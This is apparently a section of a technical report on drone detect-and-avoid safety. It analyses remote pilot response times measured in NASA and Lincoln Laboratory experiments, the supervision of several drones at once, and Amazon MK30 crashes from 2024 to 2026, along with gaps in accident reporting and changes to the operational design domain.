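The main experiments used graded alerts. A corrective alert means the drone will lose well clear unless it manoeuvres, but the pilot has time to ask air traffic control first. A warning means the pilot should manoeuvre at once and tell the controller afterwards. Each alert comes with a spoken phrase, such as "Traffic, maneuver now" for a warning.

Fern (2017), in *Detect and Avoid Display Evaluations in Support of SC-228 Minimum Operational Performance*, shows how the measured times shaped the standard. Counting back from the closest point of approach, the standard allows 35 seconds for the well-clear margin, 30 for the aircraft to manoeuvre, 15 for the pilot and 10 for the controller. The drone therefore has to detect the other aircraft about 90 seconds ahead, at a range of roughly 8 nautical miles. By the time a delivery drone detects an aircraft less than 20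 seconds ahead, these pilots would usually have lost well-clear separation already.

*Piloted "Well Clear" Performance Evaluation of Detect-and-Avoid Systems with Suggestive Guidance* (Mueller, Santiago and Watza, 2016) compares four displays. *A Model of Unmanned Aircraft Pilot Detect and Avoid Maneuver Decisions* (Guendel, Kuffner and Maki, 2017) reports three experiments, with 26, 27 and 50 pilots, and bases its model mainly on the second. *ACAS-Xu Run 5 HITL (June 2019)* (Monk, Keeler and colleagues, 2020) tests pilots with ACAS Xu. *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Monk, Rorie and colleagues) describes another NASA experiment, which gave each pilot one, three or five drones.

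| Experiment | Pilots | Task | Average response | Lost well clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four displays | 16 | One drone, 6 to 8 encounters per mission | About 25 s to corrective alerts, 15 s to warnings | From 4% to almost 20%, depending on the display |
| Lincoln Laboratory's second experiment | 27 | One drone, 18 short encounters, minor side tasks | 19 s with a call to the controller, 8 s without (fitted model) | 38 of 486 |
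| ACAS Xu | 16 | One drone, 6 scripted encounters per trial | 17 s to corrective alerts | 5% for broadcasting aircraft, 35% for those found only by radar |
| Several drones | 15 | 1, 3 or 5 drones, 6 conflicts in 40 minutes | 12 s, 15 s and 15 s | 0 of 86, 1 of 90 and 2 of 89 |

The times in the first row come from Fern's summary of an experiment with the same four displays. That summary gives lower rates of lost well clear, from zero to 9%, so the two publications probably counted failures differently.

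Mueller and colleagues found that pilots lost well clear in 40 of the 75 encounters where the first alert came less than 20 seconds before the predicted loss. In 36 of those 40, the pilot had less than ten seconds of warning. Above 20 seconds, extra warning made little difference, but the type of display still mattered. With at least 70 seconds of warning, pilots whose displays showed only traffic and alerts lost well clear in 9 of 36 encounters, compared with 8 of 96 for pilots whose displays also showed which headings and altitudes to avoid.

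### Why slow responses matter most

A pilot's average response time can be well within the limit while a dangerous share of responses arrives too late. In the Lincoln Laboratory model, a pilot takes an average of five seconds to notice a warning and form a plan, and three more to enter the manoeuvre. Both delays follow exponential distributions, so the chance that the pilot has still not acted after *t* seconds is

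P(T > t) = (5 · exp(−t/5) − 3 · exp(−t/3)) / 2

For a corrective alert, the model adds an average of 11 seconds for the controller. The standard deviation is about 6 seconds for warnings and 7.5 for corrective alerts.

| Time since the alert | No action yet, warning | No action yet, corrective alert |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 28% | 92% |
| 15 s | 11% | 67% |
| 20 s | 4% | 39% |
| 30 s | 0.6% | 8% |

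If pilots have 15 seconds to respond and take eight on average, one response in nine would be late. A pilot who always took 12 seconds would never be late, despite being slower on average. The ten-second takeover assumed earlier for the delivery drone would be too short in 28% of cases. Covering 95% of responses takes 19 seconds, which adds about 750 metres to the detection range needed at a closing speed of 80 metres per second. A fitted curve is less certain for the slowest responses than for typical ones, so a safety case should use recorded slow responses where it can.

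Pilots also responded more slowly when the other aircraft was climbing or descending. In the first Lincoln Laboratory experiment, they took 8.6 seconds on average to start calling the controller in these encounters, compared with 4.4 seconds when the other aircraft was level. The gap was smaller in the second experiment (4.5 and 3.6 seconds). Guendel and colleagues explain that a change of heading is easier to see on a map than a change of altitude. A designer who applies one average delay to every encounter would underestimate the risk from climbing and descending aircraft.

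### Approving, overriding and taking control

Approving a manoeuvre is the quickest of these tasks. Pilots have five seconds to respond to the first collision-avoidance advisory from ACAS Xu. In a preliminary test, pilots who had to enter the advisory themselves took an average of 7.4 seconds for a turn and 9.1 seconds for a combined turn and climb or descent. NASA then changed the control station to fill in the manoeuvre automatically, so the pilot only had to click "Send". The average fell to 2.9 seconds, and 97% of first responses came within the five-second limit.

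Pilots had more difficulty keeping up with later advisories. The target heading changed several times in a typical encounter, and the software did not announce these changes aloud. Pilots followed only 51% of the updates, often because the drone was already turning in the right direction. For pilot approval to work, the proposed manoeuvre should therefore stay stable for several seconds.

An override takes longer because the pilot has to judge a manoeuvre that is already under way. None of these experiments measured how quickly pilots stop a bad automatic manoeuvre. The closest test was Lincoln Laboratory's third experiment, in which software started the first manoeuvre in 30 of the 50 encounters and the pilot could then change it. The published model uses data from the second experiment, in which pilots revised their own manoeuvres. It gives an average of 12 seconds between successive manoeuvres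 during a corrective alert or warning, with 95% of revisions coming within about 20 seconds.

The eight-second average is optimistic for taking full control after a sudden handover. The pilots in these experiments were already watching the drone, and their displays showed the other aircraft's position with little or no error. A supervisor who takes over because bright light has blinded a camera must first work out which drone is affected and what has failed, and the display may not show the other aircraft.

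| Role | Warning time to allow | Display | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving | 5 s plus link delay | One stable manoeuvre, ready to send | Both directions, with a delay well below a second |
| Overriding | About 20 s plus link delay | The chosen manoeuvre, and traffic data from a second source | Both directions until the manoeuvre ends |
| Taking full control | About 30 s if already watching that drone; otherwise unmeasured | Traffic, safe headings and heights, failed equipment, remaining battery | Continuous control and up-to-date traffic data |

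None of these experiments varied link quality, so the link requirements are estimates derived from the time limits. If the link added a one-second delay in each direction, a pilot with a five-second limit would have three seconds to respond, barely more than the measured average.

### Several aircraft at once

Response time depended less on the number of drones than on whether two of them had conflicts at the same time. Monk and colleagues found that the number of drones did not significantly affect response time to single conflicts. When two drones raised corrective alerts at once, pilots dealt with the first after about 17 seconds and the second after about 30. The standard error of the second figure was 2.3 seconds, which implies a standard deviation of roughly nine seconds between pilots. Some pilots did not notice the second conflict until its alert escalated to a warning.

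The alert design contributed to this. The traffic display showed alerts for only one drone at a time, and pilots wanted more distinct sounds when two conflicts overlapped. The system also played no sound when a conflict ended. Pilots controlling five drones took an average of 70 seconds to send a drone back to its route, compared with 46 seconds for pilots controlling one.

If each further conflict took another 13 seconds, the last of 20 drones would wait more than four minutes. Independent encounters would rarely produce such a queue. At ASTM's upper figure of one encounter every four days for each drone, a supervisor of 100 drones would have 25 encounters a day, and the chance of another starting within 30 seconds after one began would be below 1%. But a shower could trigger requests for help from many drones at once.

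Estimates of how many aircraft one person can supervise vary widely. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) tested six of Wing's delivery pilots with about 30 drones in the air and then with an average of 62 or 90, depending on the week. Estimated workload stayed in the normal range, and the team wrote that the results "debunk" the theory that more drones make pilots perform worse. Aerospace America, however, reports that NASA researchers found that going from four aircraft to ten would fundamentally change the task. They based this on operators' reactions to static mock-ups, so the finding does not set a limit between four and ten.

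These results are compatible because the pilots had different jobs. Wing's drones respond to most events by themselves, and the researchers designed the aircraft encounters so that the pilots would not need to pause deliveries. The Wing study is good evidence that a person can watch a large automated fleet, but it did not test whether that person can rescue one drone in seconds. Six pilots are also too few to rule out a modest decline.

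Workload ratings may not reveal a decline in an operator's accuracy. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), operators became less accurate whenever the number of drones suddenly rose by eight, but their workload ratings showed no matching change. An operations centre that transfers a colleague's drones to a supervisor during an emergency should therefore measure the supervisor's errors as well as ask how busy the supervisor feels.

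The air-taxi company Wisk reports that one supervisor can safely manage three aircraft, even with more than one emergency at a time. Brinkmann reports that the company declined to say how many flights were simulated. According to AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft*, the researchers measured response times and task delays. Publishing those measurements would let others assess the claim.

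### Relying on the automation

A fault in the ACAS Xu experiment accidentally tested whether pilots would notice bad guidance. The control station converted safe climb rates into safe altitudes incorrectly, so it sometimes showed an unsafe climb or descent as safe. This caused six of the nine losses of well clear that followed corrective alerts about broadcasting aircraft. The briefing does not report how often pilots saw the faulty guidance and avoided the problem, so it gives no rate of over-reliance, but it does show that pilots did not reliably catch the display error.

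In the Wing study, researchers changed the text of a weather report to describe conditions in which the pilots should have paused operations. They had told the pilots roughly when to expect an update, but no alarm sounded. A few pilots had still not paused when the researchers questioned them about two and six minutes later, probably because they had not noticed the change. Even slow problems therefore need an alert that pilots must respond to.

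Real supervisors would have less reason to stay watchful than the pilots in NASA's several-drone experiment, who met six conflicts in 40 minutes. If the automation needed help in one encounter in 1,000, a supervisor with 25 encounters a day would have to act about once in 40 days. With ten drones, it would be about once a year. Guendel and colleagues recognised part of this problem. Pilots in the second experiment took an average of 3.9 seconds to notice an alert, but Guendel and colleagues set the average at five because those pilots may have been primed to respond quickly. Their data don't show whether the extra 1.1 seconds is enough.

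### Whether human takeover counts as a fallback

Some argue that a human must remain the last layer of protection. The first RTCA standard goes further and makes the pilot the main layer. The measured results support relying mainly on the pilot for large drones with long-range sensors, since pilots in the several-drone experiment stayed well clear in 262 of 265 conflicts.

Relying on a remote pilot to take over often fails when detection comes late. In the ACAS Xu experiment, the radar could detect aircraft up to 6.7 nautical miles away, and corrective alerts for aircraft found only by radar lasted about 16 seconds on average. In 37 of 65 conflicts with these aircraft, the alert escalated to a collision-avoidance advisory before the pilot had manoeuvred.

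A delivery drone has much less time. Suppose it detects an aircraft 20 seconds ahead and needs nine seconds for tracking and climbing, as in the earlier example. The pilot then has 11 seconds to respond to a warning, and the Lincoln Laboratory model predicts that 24% of responses would take longer. If the detector also missed a tenth of aircraft, the risk ratio would be about 0.31, even if every timely manoeuvre succeeded. This is just over ASTM's limit of 0.30 for aircraft that do not broadcast. If glare halved the detection range, the pilot would have only one second, and 97% of responses would be late.

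A second position is that people should handle only problems that develop slowly. About 70% of the pilots in the several-drone experiment would have been comfortable with automatic avoidance for threats that need immediate action. This division fits the measured times best, because a problem such as thickening haze leaves the supervisor minutes to decide.

The strictest position is that a safety case should give no credit for human takeover. The best argument for it is that pilots in experiments are primed to expect an alert, while a supervisor in service may have waited months for one. Results also depend on assumptions about the pilot. In *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems*, Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean (2024) found that some settings of the pilot model made simulated drones oscillate without passing each other, and they recommend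 testing a broad range of settings.

Once an encounter is under way, a small drone with a one-kilometre detection range should start its avoiding manoeuvre without waiting for approval, as the strictest position holds, although a supervisor can still have the option to intervene. For problems that develop slowly, a manufacturer can give the supervisor a deadline to respond, after which the drone starts its own fallback and lands. The safety case then does not depend on the supervisor's alertness.

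A manufacturer that wants credit for human takeover should have to measure it with people who are not expecting a conflict. Wing's researchers added simulated aircraft to a display of real traffic. An operator could do the same at unannounced times during long shifts on a training console. Testing 20 supervisors once a month this way would produce 60 results in three months. If all 60 responses met the deadline, a regulator could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of responses in similar conditions would be late.

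## Accidents and operating records

Accident investigators sometimes find conditions that no test team thought to include. The most detailed public records on drones with machine-learned perception concern Amazon's MK30. Between December 2024 and November 2026, eight of these drones crashed or struck something in six events. The published findings do not attribute any of the events to machine learning, and none involved a crewed aircraft. They are therefore better evidence about fallback modes and declared limits than about how well the MK30 detects other aircraft.

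### Two drones that shut down in the air

On 16 December 2024, two Amazon MK30 drones cut power to their propellers while landing at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, and fell from 217 and 183 feet, four minutes apart. Wrong lidar readings had led the software to treat the drones as already on the ground, according to a Bloomberg investigation carried by Claims Journal as *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, gave the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", as reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*.

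Accounts of the weather differ. Bloomberg reported light rain and, citing NTSB documents, wrote that the update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area. Both could be right if the official weather data came from an airport. For a later crash at Pendleton, the NTSB used an observation from a nautical mile away and 20 minutes after the accident, which could easily miss a light shower. Without a rain measurement from the drones, outsiders cannot establish whether the drones were within their declared weather limits.

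No fallback started because the software did not detect a fault. A fallback would have had little time to work, since a drone that loses power at 217 feet hits the ground in less than four seconds. The software needed to check the altitude reading before it stopped the motors. The input checks in ASTM F3269 could have caught a sudden jump from 217 feet to zero, but the public accounts do not include the lidar data needed to confirm that the reading changed this way.

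Amazon's previous model, the MK27, had two metal prongs underneath that moved on landing. An unnamed Bloomberg source said the software registered a landing only if two of three sensors (the lidar and the two prongs) agreed. Amazon removed the prongs from the MK30. It called Bloomberg's account misleading and said it had found other ways to do the same job. If the source described the rule correctly, one wrong lidar reading could not have shut down an MK27 in flight. But any independent measurement of height could provide the same protection, and Amazon says it now uses several inputs to prevent such errors. The FAA approved the changes on 12 March 2025.

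OECD's *Amazon Drone Incident* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the incident to an "AI malfunction". The NTSB's probable cause finding supports only a software error, and software can interpret lidar data without machine learning. A researcher who used the database to count machine-learning failures would include this case without evidence that machine learning was involved.

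### A fallback that landed on an obstacle

Amazon calls the MK30's main fallback mode a "safe contingent landing". The drone does this when it encounters unexpected weather, obstacles or air traffic, or when several systems fail. It switches from forward to vertical flight and uses its perception system to look for a clear place to land.

NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes Amazon's test of this fallback at Pendleton on 21 February 2025, in clear weather with ten miles of visibility. The team put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above the MK30 as it hovered there. The MK30 detected the other drone and descended, but struck the cart on the way down. It came to rest on the ground, then unexpectedly took off again, began to oscillate and crashed.

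The failure came during the landing, after the drone had detected the traffic and started the fallback. The NTSB gave the probable cause as a failure to keep clear of an obstacle. It did not establish whether the perception system missed the cart or the drone detected it and descended anyway because of the traffic above, and those two faults would need different repairs. The second take-off suggests another problem, since a drone that has just made an emergency landing should keep its motors off until a person has inspected it.

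Amazon had set up the cart as an obstacle, along with the traffic, to test the fallback, so this accident occurred in conditions that the fallback was meant to handle. A crash on a closed range is a reasonable way to find such a fault. The accident also supports testing fallbacks against two hazards at once, because the aircraft might have landed safely without the cart.

The NTSB's coding of the accident could mislead anyone searching for automation failures. The agency listed "Aircraft control - Pilot" under personnel issues in its findings, although its narrative says the drone detected the traffic and descended. The categories fit crewed aircraft better than drones that choose their own manoeuvres.

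### Two collisions with one crane

On 1 October 2025, two MK30s on commercial flights hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. The weather was clear and calm. The copy of the NTSB's factual report in NTSB Reports (2025), an independent search site, allows a fairly exact timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | The mobile crane arrives at the site |
| About 06:58 | Amazon's ground crews scan the area from rooftops and find no obstruction |
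| 07:30 to 08:00 | Workers raise the crane |
| 09:49:03 | The first drone's data end at about 200 feet, some 150 feet west of the crane |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone leaves the delivery centre |
| 09:58:08 | Contact with the second drone ends, some 160 feet east of the crane |
| About midday | Usual time of the next scan |

The crane was already on site during the morning scan, but nobody had raised it yet. When scans are about five hours apart, a crane raised at a random time between them will stand for two and a half hours on average before the crews look again.

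The second drone took off more than seven minutes after the first drone's data ended. If Amazon had stopped launches on that route as soon as it lost a drone without explanation, the second collision would not have happened. The Pendleton crashes also came in a pair. A fleet therefore needs its own transition criterion, such as a hold on launches after any unexplained loss.

The factual reports give the drones' positions and heights but not what their cameras detected. The second drone descended about 145 feet in its last four seconds of data, more probably because it had hit the crane and was falling than because it was trying to avoid the crane or start a fallback. An object in free fall takes about three seconds to drop that far, and the last position in NTSB Reports is beyond the crane in the drone's direction of travel.

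The crane's operator estimated that the boom reached 197 feet and that the drones hit it at 150 to 165 feet, but the flight data showed both drones at about 200 feet just before impact. An error of 40 feet would matter to a route planner because MK30s typically cruise between 180 and 377 feet, according to the FAA, and this crane could reach 300.

Amazon paused its Arizona deliveries on 2 October and resumed them the next day (Shepardson, 2025, *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*). Its internal review found no fault in its systems, according to Particle.news (*Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane*), and the company added visual inspections for moving obstructions.

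That conclusion is hard to interpret without a declared limit. Amazon lists obstacles among the things that should trigger a safe contingent landing. If the cameras should have detected a crane boom from a cruising drone, two collisions in clear air suggest a fault. If they were never meant to, the drones relied on two scans a day, and the system ODD should have limited flights to recently checked routes. FAA's *Estimated Noise Levels for Amazon Prime Air MK30 Drone* (2025), dated a month before the collisions, describes the drone as "independently safe" in unexpected situations, but an investigator can't determine from such a broad description whether the drone should have detected the crane.

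AOPA argued that two crashes into one obstacle indicate a systemic problem, which is probably right in the sense that both drones had the same weakness. Because the crashes share a cause, the second adds little evidence about how often MK30s hit things, and the two count as one event when estimating that rate.

### Cables and a building

On 18 November 2025, an MK30 in Waco, Texas, clipped an internet cable as it climbed away from a customer's backyard. It then made a safe contingent landing with some damage to its propellers. This is the clearest case in these records of the fallback ending safely in commercial service.

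On 20 November 2026, another MK30 hit a fibre-optic cable while climbing after a delivery in Huntington Woods, Michigan. According to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable*, the drone lost a propeller, came down on the roof of a garage or shed and became entangled in power lines. The power company had to cut electricity to a nearby home to remove it. Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* reports that the FAA and the NTSB are investigating.

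Both drones hit a thin cable in the same phase of flight, so whatever Amazon changed after Waco did not remove the hazard. Cables are hard for cameras to detect because they take up so few pixels. With 20 pixels per degree, as in the earlier ODD example, a cable one centimetre thick would be just over two pixels wide at five metres and less than one at 15. A detector's range for light aircraft is therefore no guide to its range for cables. The ODD for the delivery phase should state the thinnest cable the drone can detect and at what distance, or require someone to survey each backyard for cables first.

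A drone with damaged propellers was still able to land in Waco, but one that loses a whole propeller may be unable to control where it comes down.

The cause of another crash is still unclear. On 4 February 2026, an MK30 hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas. A resident's video shows it moving slowly towards the wall. According to FLYING's *Amazon Drone Suffers Another Crash in Texas* (2026), Amazon said the drone was in vertical flight but did not mention a safe contingent landing. Sources disagree about whether there was a fire. AVweb's *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building* (2026) reports that fire officials found none, while OECD's *Amazon AI Delivery Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building, Causing Property Damage* (2026), another AI-generated entry, reports a small grass fire.

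| Event | Phase of flight | Fallback | Condition and declared limits | Published cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendleton, December 2024 (two drones) | Landing | None | Rain disputed, so unclear | Wrong altitude after a software update |
| Pendleton, February 2025 | Hovering at the delivery point | Started, then hit a cart | Inside what the fallback was meant to handle | Failure to keep clear of an obstacle |
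| Tolleson, October 2025 (two drones) | Cruise | None reported | Good weather; no stated limit for new obstacles | None in the factual reports |
| Waco, November 2025 | Climb after delivery | Landed with minor damage | No stated limit for cables | Cable strike |
| Richardson, February 2026 | Vertical flight | Not reported | Unclear without a cause | None |
| Huntington Woods, November 2026 | Climb after delivery | Not reported | No stated limit for cables | Cable strike; under investigation |

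### What reporting rules miss

US reporting duties depend mostly on injury and damage. The NTSB did not investigate the Waco cable strike, which a spokesperson called a "non-action event". Amazon reported it to the FAA, and the public learned of it after CNBC obtained a video. News coverage of the Richardson crash also included a resident's recording. A similar accident in an empty field might never become public, so the known cases probably over-represent places with people and cameras.

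Official labels do not always reflect severity. The NTSB classed the December 2024 test crashes as accidents but the Tolleson collisions as incidents, although the collisions also caused substantial damage and a battery fire. This fits the US definition, which counts substantial damage to an unmanned aircraft as an accident only if the aircraft has an airworthiness certificate or approval. The MK30 in the February 2025 test had an experimental certificate, while the Tolleson drones flew under an exemption. A count of only "accidents" could therefore include crashes at Amazon's closed test range but omit its collisions over a town.

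An unnecessary switch to the fallback mode is even less likely to be reported. If a drone lands on an empty lawn because its monitor misread a shadow, the operator may log the event, but with nobody hurt and nothing damaged, it falls below the thresholds for mandatory reporting. A regulator who sees only the landings that caused injury or damage cannot tell how often the monitor triggers a switch.

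Records of near misses usually depend on a person noticing them. In June 2026 a JetBlue crew reported hitting a drone near New York's JFK airport, but the airline found "no damage or evidence of a collision", according to South China Morning Post's *Passenger jet reports striking drone approaching JFK airport to land* (2026). The same day, a helicopter pilot reported almost hitting a large remote-controlled plane at 500 feet. ABC7 New York's *Helicopter pilot reports 2nd near miss with remote-controlled plane near JFK* (2026) reported that the FAA had told local authorities but was not investigating. In Britain, a light-aircraft pilot refused to cooperate with an inquiry into a near miss with a commercial drone over Sheffield, according to sUAS News' *‘Gender reveal’ stunt pilot slammed after drone mid-air near-miss* (2026).

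Drones with detect and avoid could improve these records by logging every aircraft they track, but the logs would still omit the most important encounters, those in which the drone fails to detect the other aircraft. Suppose a drone detects 90% of nearby aircraft, and their pilots spot the drone 10% of the time, independently. Out of 100 encounters, the drone misses ten, and in nine of those the pilot does not see the drone either. Nobody would know about those nine unless the operator later compared its flight logs with radar or ADS-B tracks. For aircraft that do not broadcast their position, the operator would need radar or microphones on the ground, at least in a sample of places.

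Accident records include collisions between drones and crewed aircraft. In February 2020, a helicopter filming an off-road race in California collided with a small DJI drone, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on the case. Nobody was hurt. The drone was flying under the rules for small drones kept within sight of their pilots, so the case shows that the hazard is real but provides no evidence about machine-learned avoidance.

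### Fleet figures without a denominator

A regulator needs to know how much the drones flew to calculate a crash rate. FLYING reported after the Waco incident that Amazon had passed 100 deliveries in 2023 and had given no update since. The four known events in commercial service from October 2025 to November 2026 would amount to one in 2,500 deliveries if Amazon had made 10,000 in that time, or one in 250,000 if it had made a million. If Amazon reached its goal of 500 million drone deliveries a year by about the end of the decade, the first rate would produce 200,000 such events a year and the second 2,000.

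The drone delivery companies Wing and Zipline have together completed more than two million deliveries, according to FLYING. If each took 15 minutes, that is about 500,000 flight hours. ASTM's upper figure is one encounter with a crewed aircraft every 96 flight hours, so the two fleets may have had as many as 5,200 encounters, far more than any flight trial in the published research. But it is impossible to tell from a delivery total how the drones responded to those encounters, or how many took place in haze or low sun.

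Operators should report flight hours, avoidance manoeuvres, fallbacks by cause, unnecessary switches, and aircraft that the drone missed but another source detected. Any one of these figures can mislead without the others. Fewer fallbacks could mean that the detector has improved or that the operator has loosened the monitor's threshold. If the number of missed aircraft also rises, the second explanation is more likely.

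Companies may be reluctant to publish such data because competitors could learn from it and because a company that counts every minor event can look worse than one that counts only crashes. A regulator could reduce both problems by setting common definitions, collecting the data confidentially and publishing combined figures for each condition.

### Changing the ODD after approval

Operators sometimes discover only after they start flying that their operational design domain (ODD) omits a relevant condition. After Amazon began deliveries in Arizona, it found that dust could interfere with the MK30's altitude sensors in "extremely rare cases". It paused commercial flights from January to April 2025 and changed the altitude-sensing system. It could in principle have excluded dusty air from the ODD and kept flying in other conditions, but only if its crews or drones could measure dust reliably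 enough to know when to stop.

Field data can justify narrowing an ODD much sooner than widening it. Suppose an authority approves a detector on the basis that it misses no more than 10% of aircraft, and it then misses four of the first ten it encounters in low sun. An acceptable detector would miss at least that many only about 1.3% of the time, so the authority can reasonably prohibit flight towards a low sun while the manufacturer investigates. To get the restriction lifted, the manufacturer might need 59 detections in those conditions without a miss, as in a flight trial.

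Collecting those 59 encounters could take a fleet of a hundred drones about a year. If each drone flew eight hours a day, the fleet would have about eight encounters a day at ASTM's upper figure. The estimate assumes that 2% of these would occur in the sun angles of interest. Pooling data from several operators of the same drone would help, as would testing the camera on every aircraft that broadcasts its position, even when it passes too far away to need avoiding. Gliders and ultralights would still need separate flights, because they may be harder to see than the aircraft that broadcast.

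Widening the operational design domain is also difficult in practice because a drone that stays within it collects no ordinary flight data outside it. To collect data there, the operator can leave the camera recording after the drone switches to a fallback mode, or fly in the excluded conditions with observers who take responsibility for avoiding traffic.

Software updates can make data from earlier versions obsolete. If the manufacturer retrains its network every three months, no version will be in service for the year it takes to collect 59 encounters. The manufacturer can avoid starting again by saving images from these encounters, keeping them out of the training data, and testing every new version on them. The December 2024 crashes are a good reason to retest ordinary software after each update too, including the code that interprets altitude.

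US operators already need FAA approval to change their operations. The FAA's *Amazon Prime Air Amendment to Operations Specifications (OpSpecs)* (2025), for example, reviewed the environmental effects of new terms for Amazon's Oregon test flights. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) explains that operators must also show how they will detect and avoid other aircraft to get permission for BVLOS flights. A request to add a city would be a natural time for the FAA to check that evidence against field data.

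Location can affect how often a drone meets a difficult condition such as low sun. Amazon expanded its drone operations from Arizona and Texas to the Detroit area in November 2025. On the shortest day of the year, the sun stays below 20 degrees for about five and a half of Detroit's nine hours of daylight, compared with about four of Houston's ten. A good overall safety record in Texas would therefore be weak evidence that winter flights in Michigan are safe.
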